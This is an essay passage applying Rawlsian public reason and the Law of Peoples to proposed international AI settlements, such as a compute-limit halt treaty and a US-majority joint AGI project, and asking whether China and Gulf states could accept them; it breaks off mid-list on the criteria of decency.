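# Justifying a Global AI Settlement to Non-Liberal States and Peoples

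## Public reason and what a global AI settlement would ask of states

A global AI settlement would be a lasting international arrangement that fixes who may build or use advanced AI, and on what terms. None exists yet, but researchers have drafted several, mostly out of fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control or give their owners unmatched power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt covering only the cautious countries leaves the rest free to carry on, so a halt has to cover every country.

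A global AI settlement would cover governments and populations that disagree about freedom, religion and authority. American law bars the state from establishing a religion. Saudi Arabia's basic law names the Quran and the Prophet's tradition as the kingdom's constitution, and China's constitution places the country under the leadership of the Communist Party. The settlement would bind all of them to one rule on AI, which would govern their laboratories and data centres and perhaps what an AI system may tell a citizen. Its defenders would have to explain what gives anyone the right to impose that rule.

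### Legitimacy and public reason

Philosophers treat this as a question about legitimacy, meaning the rightful exercise of political power. Whether people believe their rulers' power is rightful is a separate question, since they can be mistaken either way.

Public reason is one account of what makes power legitimate. It requires binding rules to be justified by reasons that all reasonable people subject to them can accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the idea has roots in Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau and owes its present influence largely to the American philosopher John Rawls. It is meant for societies with lasting disagreements, because its defenders assume that people who reason freely and in good faith still arrive at different religions and moralities, and that further argument will not bring them to agree. Rawls called this condition reasonable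 pluralism. Under it, people hold different comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, philosophical or moral views about what is of value in life as a whole. Catholicism is one, and so are some kinds of liberalism, such as the belief that a life has worth only if the person living it chose it freely.

One legislator might defend a law closing shops on Sundays on the ground that God commanded rest on that day. A Jewish or atheist shopkeeper would have no reason to accept this without changing their religious beliefs. Another legislator might defend the law because shop workers need one day a week that they can count on spending with their families. The shopkeeper could weigh that reason without converting, even if they still disliked the law. But a shared reason is not enough by itself to justify a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives the example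 of an anti-poverty programme that rests on a shared concern for the poor but still lacks a justification, because other programmes would reduce poverty more. Similarly, if staggered rest days protected workers just as well, concern for workers would no longer support closing every shop on Sunday.

The same entry condenses the requirement into the principle that a coercive law *L* has a public justification within a public *P* if and only if each member *i* of *P* has sufficient reason *R*ᵢ to endorse *L*. A reason is sufficient for someone when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. The disputes are about how to fill in the variables, and all of them matter for AI.

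One dispute concerns *R*ᵢ. Consensus theorists, who are the majority, hold that the reasons must be ones that everybody can share, or at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists let each person have a different reason, provided others can see why it counts as a reason by that person's own standards. An Islamic jurist and a secular economist could then each have a sufficient reason to limit AI training, even if neither found the other's persuasive. Consensus theorists would exclude the jurist's theology, and also the economist's utilitarianism if that is a comprehensive doctrine.

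Theories of public reason also have to say what it means for a person to "have" a reason. Because people are often misinformed, theorists imagine them with better information and clearer thinking, and ask what they would or should accept, rather than counting only what they now believe. A little of this idealisation is harmless, but with a lot of it the conclusion may come from the theorist. If an idealised Saudi citizen reasons like a Harvard liberal, a justification addressed to that citizen offers actual Saudis very little. Defenders of public reason commonly present it as following from a conception of persons as free and equal, and they hold that liberal institutions pass its test while illiberal ones fail. Someone who starts from duty to God, or from the harmony of the community, can reasonably suspect that this result was built into the test.

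The most widely endorsed argument for accepting so demanding a standard appeals to respect. The philosopher Charles Larmore argues that forcing people to comply for reasons they could not reasonably accept treats them as objects of coercion and ignores their capacity to think. Other defenders appeal to civic friendship, a valuable relation among citizens who justify their common rules to one another, or to justice as fair cooperation among free and equal citizens. Civic friendship offers little support for applying the standard between an American and a Saudi, who are not fellow citizens, and the argument from justice assumes the conception of citizenship that is in dispute. The argument from respect requires only that somebody coerces somebody else, so it looks the most likely to support global public reason, which applies the same requirement to international rules and institutions (Rawls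 himself developed a separate theory for relations between societies).

Within a country, Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials, such as the structure of government and the basic liberties, and to matters of basic justice. A treaty on postage rates would not qualify, but an AI settlement that lasted for decades and decided who may hold such an important technology would be much closer to a constitution.

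### Consent and correctness

States ordinarily take on treaty obligations by agreeing to them, but whether a government agrees does not settle whether the terms are justified by public reason. A government may sign because it needs chips or because a stronger neighbour has threatened it, and its signature is then little evidence that it has good reason to accept the terms. Another government may refuse out of pride despite having every reason to join. The early social contract theorists faced a domestic version of this difficulty, and over time the tradition moved from what people do agree to towards what they have reason to agree to. A government's signature also may not express the consent of its population, which has to live with the result and, in much of the world, had no part in choosing the government.

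Public reason requires more of a rule than correctness. Those who live under the rule must also have reasons, from where they stand, to accept it. Suppose it is true that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if somebody built it soon. A rule against building it would then be a good rule whoever objected, just as a weight limit on a bridge is a good rule whatever each driver believes. But that would not be enough to satisfy public reason if some of those bound by the rule had no reason of their own to accept it.

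In the AI case the gap between the two may be narrower than it first appears, because the danger is largely an empirical matter that people of any faith can investigate. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be intolerable, so their case does not depend on certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. But a settlement must also determine who sits on its council, who may inspect whom, and who gets the profits, and being right about the risk of extinction is not enough to decide these questions.

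### The terms of a real draft

The full 2025 text of the draft, which has fifteen articles, shows how much there is to justify. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction.

Its central limit applies to training, the process that produces an AI model, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. No party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate ceiling of 10²³ covers further training of existing models. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main limit. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because algorithms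 improve. On the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year.

Before a training run in the middle band, the state must report the training code, the data and the expected amount of computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors then give or withhold written approval.

States must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility they have declared. The threshold is 16 chips because that many need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. States get 120 days to find and register their clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days. After that, inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use can keep the sites under continuous watch. If the governing council calls for a challenge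 inspection of a suspicious site, the government concerned must open it within 24 hours. It may face up to 20 such inspections a year.

Two further obligations reach deeper into domestic life, and they are difficult for different kinds of states. Each party must ban and punish research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and must not allow anyone to teach or publish it. A country with strong protections for speech will find that hard. According to the draft's commentary, American courts never resolved whether comparable secrecy rules for nuclear research are constitutional. Each party must also protect whistleblowers who report violations, treat their confidentiality agreements as void, and offer asylum to those who flee other countries. A one-party state may well find this harder to accept than the research ban.

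Very few states would hold power over all this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft begins as a deal between the United States and China because those two lead in AI, and other nations join later. The two are initially the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus and can amend the agreement. Each member can also veto the technical staff's decisions. Other parties may send recommendations, but the council can ignore them, and an amendment takes effect for every party once the council members agree. A state such as Brazil would therefore consent to terms that two other governments could later rewrite.

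The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, although they intend the restrictions to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A party may withdraw, but it must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. States that never join cannot buy AI chips without special authorisation and, as a last resort, may face force. Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement is missing. The text is still a more useful indication of what a serious halt would involve than a vaguer one would be.

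### Alternatives to a halt

Other proposals distribute power differently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe, besides moratoria, regulation through an international agency and an international monopoly on advanced research, modelled on early American plans for atomic energy. They warn that such schemes face some of the obstacles that long frustrated international control of atomic energy. Better algorithms are also likely to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware in the long run.

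In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Belfield would combine these with domestic rules tied to computing power and an American-led partnership of allies to build the most advanced systems. Critics doubt that one agency can do for AI what the IAEA does for uranium, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records an expectation that many overlapping bodies will emerge instead. Such proposals also depend on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no such tool yet works well enough for governance.

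Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most developed alternative to a halt, a joint project in which a group of states would build AGI and then superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft agreement's ceiling, would need the project's permission. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later but would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would not accept it as one.

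Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Major decisions, including the choice of principles that the AI must follow, would need two thirds of the vote. Because the founders would together hold 67 per cent, they could carry any major decision without outside support, even if China bought every share on offer. Forethought concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some check on a single country. China would therefore lack the veto it has under the draft halt, and neither scheme reserves a deciding role for any other non-liberal state.

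### A settlement in five clauses

The following hypothetical settlement includes every kind of demand that a state might have to accept, because no actual proposal contains them all.

1. **Training limit.** No state trains, or allows anyone in its territory to train, an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation.
2. **Inspection.** Every party declares its large computing sites and admits foreign inspectors to them.
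3. **Non-parties.** Parties withhold advanced chips from states that have not joined, and may take further measures against a non-party that builds what clause 1 forbids.
4. **Benefits.** States that comply receive access to the permitted systems and a share of the gains from them.
5. **Values.** Advanced systems everywhere must respect a stated list of values and political freedoms. No government, for instance, may use them to persecute people for their religion or their political opinions.

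Clauses 1 to 3 follow the draft halt but leave out its specific numbers. Clause 4 has an older precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers undertook to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. The draft halt offers joining states less, mainly permission to go on owning and using AI chips under supervision. Forethought would give even non-members part of the profits if they stay below the training limit and do not attack members.

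Clause 5 is unusual in laying down political values for AI systems. None of the draft halt's fifteen articles does this for the systems it permits, so a Chinese official could accept the whole text without conceding anything about free speech in an AI's answers. Forethought's treaty comes closer to prescribing such values. Its constraints on the AI's principles should prevent the system from being loyal to any single country or person, and it includes a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or "to persecute people on its own soil". Those two promises are in tension, since a government accused of persecution will usually reply that the matter falls within its sovereignty.

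The clauses also differ in how much prior agreement they require. A government can back a training limit because it fears losing control of a machine, whatever its views on religion or elections, but backing a list of political freedoms means taking a position on political freedom. Clause 2 falls between these, since the case for inspection is technical but admitting foreign officials raises the question of who holds authority in a country. Clauses that look separable on paper may also be inseparable in a negotiation. A liberal country's parliament might refuse to share benefits with a police state unless the settlement included clause 5, and the police state might refuse to join if it did.

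### Why China and the Gulf states matter

Without China, a settlement would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. It is less clear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, it neither talks nor acts as though it were, and they think American belief in a race could push China into one. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety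 channel*, 2026).

China is weaker in chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while the country tried to develop its own, and Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent speaks for one side, so his estimate deserves some caution. The gap still affects what each party would give up in a settlement. The draft halt restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and on a strict reading China would have to stop trying to catch up. The United States would give up its lead in AI models, a loss that Scher and colleagues openly accept.

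The Gulf monarchies matter mainly as hosts for AI computing. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates develop some models of their own, but most of their influence in AI comes from state wealth, cheap energy and large data centres that run on imported American chips. A settlement based on chip counts has to cover chips wherever they are located. American export policy already reaches chips abroad. In the same week as Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. With a threshold of 16 H100s, practically every commercial AI data centre in the Gulf would be open to inspection. Yet no Gulf state has a seat on the draft's initial council or a place among Forethought's founders, so under either scheme the Gulf states would start out subject to rules that others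 had written.

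## How Rawls derives rules for liberal and non-liberal peoples

Public reason began as a doctrine for a single democratic country, where citizens already regard one another as free and equal. An AI settlement needs terms that societies whose citizens don't see one another this way could also accept. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) proposed a procedure for finding such terms. He was thinking of war, human rights and poverty rather than AI, but the procedure covers any lasting rules between societies.

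In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls addresses a narrower question than the title suggests, namely what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal society should follow. He then checks whether that policy is also reasonable from the point of view of non-liberal societies. Their views therefore enter only after the policy has been worked out from a liberal standpoint, which matters when interpreting his conclusion that it is reasonable for them too.

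Rawls distinguishes five types of society. Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, honour basic human rights, follow a common-good idea of justice and consult their members. His example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Liberal and decent peoples together are the "well-ordered" peoples, and only they send representatives to the imagined meetings to agree on the rules. Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable Law of Peoples. Burdened societies live under historical, social or economic conditions that make a well-ordered government very hard to achieve. Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions. Whether China and the Gulf monarchies would send representatives therefore depends on which type they belong to.

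### Peoples rather than states or persons

For Rawls, a liberal people has a government that answers to it, shared sympathies that make its members want to live under one government, and a moral character that leads it to offer other peoples fair terms and keep them, provided the others do the same. Realist theories of international politics instead describe a state that pursues power and wealth and is fair only when that serves its interests. Rawls denies peoples two powers that states had under traditional international law, the power to go to war to advance their policies and the power to treat their own populations as they liked.

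Peoples still have an interest in protecting their territory, independence, institutions and citizens' well-being. They also want self-respect, so they insist that others treat them as equals. Rawls attributes the pursuit of national glory and relative economic strength only to states. Much of the case for winning an AI race appeals to these motives. A government that wants advanced AI to defend its territory may be acting for a people, but one that wants it so that its rivals fall behind is not.

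Some liberals would rather start with persons, imagining representatives of every human being who choose principles for the whole world without knowing the nationality or wealth of those they represent. Rawls expects such a meeting to give everyone the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy. He objects that liberal governments would then have to push every other society towards liberalism, without anyone having shown that non-liberal societies deserve this treatment. In an earlier essay, also called *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) gave a more practical reason for starting with peoples. Peoples organised under governments already exist all over the world, and workable principles have to be acceptable to their considered public opinion.

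In that essay Rawls saw no clear answer in advance about where to begin and suggested trying the alternatives and weighing them, but he did little of this. Tushnet (2001), in a review of *The Law of Peoples*, follows the philosopher Charles Beitz in noting that Rawls made no systematic comparison between the Law of Peoples and cosmopolitan liberalism, the view that the same principles of justice apply to everyone everywhere. Rawls had, however, compared his domestic principles with their main competitor, utilitarianism.

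Leif Wenar's *The Unity of Rawls's Work* (2004) defends starting with peoples better than Rawls himself did. It reads Rawls's book as a theory of legitimacy, in which international rules must be acceptable to the people they coerce, at least insofar as those people are rational and either reasonable or decent. No religion or philosophy can supply the content of these rules, because the world contains even more religions and philosophies than any one country does. Within a democracy, Rawls solved this problem by building on the public political culture, meaning its institutions, the traditions of interpreting them, and its well-known historic texts. Wenar thinks Rawls did the same for the world. The global political culture has many ideas about how peoples should treat one another but few about how a person in one society should relate to a person in another, so the rules have to be rules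 for peoples.

On this reading, nobody has to believe that peoples matter more than persons. Peoples are the parties because the available shared ideas are about peoples. That claim about the shared ideas is the weak point, because human rights treaties and refugee law are also part of the global political culture, and they are about individuals. Wenar could reply that governments disagree too much about the deeper idea of persons as free and equal for anyone to build on it. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that could stop being true.

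### Two original positions

Rawls derives the rules using the original position, a thought experiment in which parties choose principles without knowing facts that would bias them. He uses it first inside a liberal society, which he treats as closed to the outside world. Representatives of the citizens choose principles of justice for the society's main institutions. A "veil of ignorance" hides the citizens' wealth, talents and religion from them.

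Rawls then uses the original position a second time, with representatives of liberal peoples instead of individual citizens. They know that conditions in their society are good enough for constitutional democracy. They do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to others, its natural resources or its level of economic development. Rawls leaves this list of unknowns open, and AI capability clearly belongs on it. A representative who knew that the world's leading AI company was based in their country would favour rules that protected the company's lead.

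Rawls gives decent peoples a separate original position at the international level. They have no domestic original position, because he regards it as a liberal device that does not fit their ideas of justice. Their representatives accept an equal footing with others because decent peoples have no aggressive aims. These peoples want independence, security, trade, help when in need, and protection for the human rights and good of their members. Rawls concludes that their representatives would adopt the same principles as the liberal representatives.

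Rawls argues by analogy that a society that treats its members unequally can consistently demand equal treatment from other societies. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the first has a hierarchy, and universities can deal with one another as equals however they choose their presidents. The analogy reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does less for members whom a society excludes from power, because treating their government as an equal abroad does not give them a say.

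The veil of ignorance also hides less than it could. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, notes that the parties know whether they represent a liberal or a decent people. The two groups deliberate separately rather than bargain with each other and, if Rawls is right, choose the same principles.

A joint meeting of representatives from liberal and decent peoples would be a better model for an AI settlement. Rawls allows one when these peoples form a federation or regional association, which a settlement with its own council and inspectors resembles. He does not specify whether the representatives would know if they represented a liberal or a decent people. If they did not know, each would have to choose rules that both kinds of people could accept.

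### The eight principles

Rawls expects both meetings to adopt the following principles, put here in slightly simplified form.

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples keep the treaties and other commitments they make.
3. All peoples are equal, and each must be a party to any agreement that binds it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
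5. Peoples may defend themselves but may not start wars for any other reason.
6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe certain limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples assist societies whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent political order.

Seven of these principles appeared in the 1993 essay, and Rawls later added the duty of assistance. He took all eight from the history and practice of international law rather than deducing them from the original position, and the parties find no reason to depart from them. The parties debate only how to interpret these principles, whereas in the domestic case they compare rival theories of justice, such as utilitarianism. One question of interpretation is which cases of grave human rights violations require an exception to non-intervention.

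Rawls excludes utilitarianism from consideration because it would allow a large gain for some peoples to outweigh a loss for another, and no people organised under its own government would accept that as a first principle. Defenders of an AI settlement therefore could not justify ruining one country's economy merely by citing a larger total benefit elsewhere. They would need to show that the country itself had reason to accept the terms.

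Rawls's principles may not suit a new technology like advanced AI. Pogge objects that Rawls's domestic parties choose a standard for judging institutions, which citizens can apply again as circumstances change, while his international parties endorse a fixed set of rules directly. Rawls calls his list incomplete and expects the parties to add guidelines for trade and cooperative organisations. That leaves room for an AI agency but provides no standard for choosing between designs. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, goes further. He accepts the method of letting representatives of peoples choose, but argues that they would choose quite different principles if they took into account that a global basic structure already exists and is itself a subject of justice. A settlement on advanced AI would become a large part of that structure, which strengthens his objection.

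### What peoples may say to one another

Rawls's theory includes both a domestic and an international form of public reason. Citizens of a liberal society use the domestic form to argue about their constitution. It consists of a family of liberal conceptions of justice, all of which treat citizens as free and equal. Peoples use the international form to argue about their relations with one another. Its content is the Law of Peoples, which treats *peoples* as free and equal. It cannot assume that persons are free and equal, because decent peoples do not see their members that way. They see a person first as a member of a group, such as an association or estate, with duties and a role in it.

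Rawls's argument for human rights shows the difference most clearly. He argues that no system of social cooperation can do without these rights. Where a government regularly violates them, its subjects obey only because they are forced to, as slaves are. He does not base human rights on the equal worth of all human beings, since many decent peoples might reject that idea as Western or liberal. In a note on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he counts the right to life and the ban on torture as human rights proper, but classes Article 1, which declares all human beings free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration.

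An American president who wanted limits on AI surveillance could tell Congress that surveillance violates citizens' equal liberty, but that argument would not be enough for Kazanistan. There, the president could argue that a government that uses AI to hunt down a religious minority has stopped cooperating with its subjects and only commands them. Rawls treats giving such reasons as a moral duty of officials, not a legal one.

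The reasons must also satisfy reciprocity, which means that whoever proposes a rule must think it reasonable for other peoples to accept it as equals, and not because a stronger power dominates them. Rawls uses this requirement to answer the charge that his theory is merely Western. He argues that the rules should be judged by what they require of other societies, not by where they came from, and that no society can dismiss equality among peoples as a Western idea. He is probably right that few governments would ask for less than equality, though some would ask for more.

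### The five clauses behind the veil

Suppose a representative considers the five-clause settlement without knowing whether their people lead the world in AI, host rented chips, or do neither.

**The training limit** restricts what a people may do on its own territory, which engages principle 1, and requires it to give up military uses of advanced AI, which engages principle 5. It satisfies principle 3 because it applies to all peoples alike. Behind the veil, the representative does not know whether its people is ahead or behind in AI, so neither position can influence the choice. If there is good evidence that unrestricted training could kill everyone, the limit protects every interest the representative is there to protect. The veil does not hide this evidence, because it is general, but it does not make the evidence stronger either. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would have much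 less reason to agree.

The limit would mean lost growth and perhaps slower medical progress. Wenar reads Rawls as holding that well-ordered peoples have no fundamental interest in wealth beyond what their institutions need. In a later essay, *Why Rawls is not a Cosmopolitan Egalitarian* (2006), Wenar calls this indifference to prosperity startling. Such indifference makes a halt too easy to justify. People die when a cure arrives ten years late, and Rawls himself includes the well-being of citizens among a people's interests.

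**Inspection** by agreement is not intervention, so it does not breach principle 4. Rawls also gives a reason to want it. Peoples keep fair terms when they are assured that others are keeping them, and nobody could have that assurance about hidden data centres. His limits on sovereignty do not justify inspection by themselves, since he introduces them to prevent aggression and protect human rights. Clause 2 therefore needs consent, which brings in principles 2 and 3. A representative who did not know whether they spoke for Brazil or China would agree to open the country's sites if every other people did the same and if inspectors came from many countries. The draft halt described earlier gives American and Chinese inspectors the deciding role in approving training runs, and few representatives would accept that unless they knew they spoke for the United States or China.

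**The clause on non-parties** is harder to justify, because principle 3 makes peoples parties to the agreements that bind them, and a non-party has not agreed to this one. Withholding chips also raises a question of fair trade. Rawls's representatives favour open, competitive markets, on the assumption that the wealthier economies will not monopolise them or form a cartel. An embargo by the few countries that control advanced chips comes close to a cartel. A representative would still fear a non-party that trained a dangerous system, so the likely compromise is an embargo limited to the chips needed for such training. Any "further measures" fall under principles 4 and 5, and depend on what self-defence permits.

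**Benefits** fall under principle 8, the duty of assistance, which ends once every society can maintain a just or decent government. Rawls imagines two well-ordered countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a more leisurely life, and after some decades the first is twice as rich. He sees no reason to tax the richer country for the benefit of the other, which made its own choice.

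That example gives little support to a country that wants to keep all the gains from AI. Under the settlement, the poorer country would have promised not to train the systems that made the other rich, rather than chosen leisure. Rawls expects cooperative organisations to give larger returns to those who contribute more, and giving up a technology is a contribution. Clause 4 is therefore better supported by principle 3 and fair cooperation than by aid to the poor.

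**The clause on values** falls under principle 6, and only part of it passes. Rawls's list of human rights includes life, freedom from slavery, personal property, equal treatment of like cases, and enough liberty of conscience to secure freedom of religion. A ban on using AI to persecute people for their faith fits this list. Decent peoples must also allow some political dissent, so a ban on using AI to jail critics has a good chance of passing. They need not allow free speech on the liberal model or give each person an equal vote. If the clause required AI systems everywhere to uphold such freedoms, decent peoples would be asked to become liberal, and their representatives would refuse it.

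A liberal country might try to win non-liberal peoples' agreement by making the benefits in clause 4 conditional on a longer list in clause 5. Rawls opposes this. He thinks an organisation of well-ordered peoples should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would cause serious conflict among them. He also thinks a liberal people should not subsidise such changes as part of its foreign policy, although its private citizens may raise money for them.

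### Unequal votes and reserved capability

Rawls allows organisations to treat peoples unequally in some ways, provided that a baseline of equality is in place and the inequalities serve ends the peoples share. For example, larger peoples may pay higher dues and receive larger returns. He mentions the World Bank as a rough model for a cooperative bank, and the real World Bank ties most votes to shareholdings, so weighted voting does not in itself fail this test.

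The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much greater inequality in Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could make them alone. The plan gives two different rules for major decisions. Its summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members, while the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the appendix's rule, the United States could pass a major decision with the help of friendly states that had bought shares, even if every other founder objected. Under the summary's rule, it would need the agreement of at least five other founders.

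Major decisions include amending the treaty and judging whether a country is in good standing. A country that lost its standing would lose its benefits and its access to AI-related trade. Yet most countries would have almost no say in these decisions. If nearly all of them stayed in good standing, the shares set aside for them would give India about 1 per cent and Saudi Arabia about 0.05 per cent. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board.

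MacAskill gives two reasons for the American majority. It makes the project feasible, since the United States already dominates economically, politically and in AI, and it allows quick decisions. The first reason depends on American power, which the veil of ignorance hides. On Wenar's account, fairness among peoples means that their size, power and prosperity should not be basic in setting the terms on which they cooperate. Rawls wanted his theory to be realistic, but he rejected a compromise between power and justice because the terms of that compromise would depend on power.

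The voting weights reflect bargaining power more than contribution, because the plan fixes the founders' shares in advance. Only 23 per cent is for sale to all buyers together, so China and Saudi Arabia could not match the American stake however much they were willing to pay. This weakens a possible defence of the weights, that votes track investment as they do in a bank.

A stronger defence starts from Rawls's domestic theory. As Pogge reports, Rawls thought that extra votes for the better educated could be perfectly just if they led to better government and so made everyone else's basic liberties more secure. By the same reasoning, a representative might accept an American majority if it made every people safer. MacAskill fears a dictatorship if one country builds superintelligence alone, and stalemate if the United Nations runs the project. He rates his plan as more legitimate than an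 American project and less legitimate than a UN one. Behind the veil, a small share of the votes is certainly better than none. But the representative would also ask whether a more equal rule could be just as safe, such as one requiring major decisions to also have the support of most member countries. MacAskill's case against such rules is mainly that the United States would not accept them. That may well be true, and it may be a good reason for other governments to accept the terms they are offered, but it does not make those terms fair between equals.

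Reserving the technology itself for a few holders raises a similar problem, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That date has nothing to do with which states would best guard such weapons, and India, which considers the treaty discriminatory, has always refused to sign it. Rawls thought liberal and decent peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves but would have to keep some as long as outlaw states existed. He did not say which peoples should keep them. A representative could agree to such a reserve as protection for all, and would then want a say in who held it and for how long.

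The nuclear treaty does somewhat better on these points than the AI plans. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm makes the inequality officially temporary, although they have been slow to act on it. They can block amendments, but an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the draft halt, two governments could amend the terms for everyone, which is very hard to reconcile with principle 3. MacAskill also describes his treaty as interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But by then the project might already have built superintelligence, and its members would be negotiating with countries that had no comparable power.

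MacAskill tries to prevent any one country from seizing control. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. A representative behind the veil would ask for safeguards like these, but would also want countries outside the founding group to hold some of the switches and parts of the model, since they have the most to fear from the founders acting together.

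### The individuals behind the peoples

Pogge thinks Rawls makes a serious mistake by considering only the interests of peoples when choosing international rules, even though his domestic theory considers only the interests of individuals. The parties want each people to be able to maintain its institutions, which may require meeting basic needs, but beyond that they do not care how poor individuals are. Pogge also complains that Rawls never explains what counts as a people. The Kurds live in several states and govern none of them as a nation. A treaty among governments would also leave them without a representative of their own.

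Rawls excluded individual interests partly to accommodate decent peoples. Pogge has a good reply. Decent peoples, by definition, care about the human rights and good of their members, and liberal peoples care about the well-being of theirs. The parties could therefore give weight to the interests that both kinds of people already recognise, without assuming that persons are free and equal. In an AI settlement this would matter most for clause 4. A ruling family could receive a country's whole share of the gains and spend it on itself, as long as the country's basic institutions stayed decent. A representative who gave even a little weight to individuals would want the medicines and income to reach the population.

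Wenar accepts that Rawls's theory shows no direct concern for individuals. He attributes this to Rawls's interest in legitimate coercion rather than in the unequal fates of people born in different countries. On his reading, individuals still matter because the rules must be acceptable to them. This weakens the charge of incoherence but does not answer Pogge's more modest proposal, since a rule that took account of interests that all sides recognise would be no less acceptable to the people it coerced.

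Pogge also worries about bargaining. In a longer manuscript of *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he argues that principles 2 and 3 may allow formally equal peoples to negotiate whatever economic terms they can get. Rawls rejected this approach within a country because the rich would use their stronger position to reshape the rules in their favour. Between countries, it could produce a world economy whose rules reflect the power of the states that wrote them. An AI settlement that began as a deal between two governments, and that others joined because they needed chips, would fit this description even if every state signed voluntarily.

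Rawls recognised this problem. He assumed that trade stays fair only under fair background conditions, and he required that unjustified effects on the distribution of wealth be corrected. He also had the parties choose standards for cooperative organisations behind the veil, where nobody knows who is strong. The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats the signatures as sufficient. A country that joined only because the existing members controlled its supply of chips would have given consent that international law recognises, but its representative behind the veil might have rejected the terms.

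## Which societies count as decent, and whether China and the Gulf states do

Rawls lets only liberal and decent peoples choose the rules for relations between societies. If China or Saudi Arabia is neither, it has no representative behind the veil of ignorance, and an AI settlement could be fair in his sense without being acceptable to its government. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are not liberal, so whether they are represented depends on what Rawls means by "decent".

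### The criteria of decency

Rawls lists and explains the criteria for decency rather than deducing them from a definition, and he leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance as a member in good standing. The criteria amount to five requirements.

1. **Peaceful aims.** The society pursues its ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may seek influence abroad, but only in ways that leave other societies their independence and their religious and civil liberties.
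2. **Human rights.** Its legal system secures Rawls's short list of basic rights for all members of the people.
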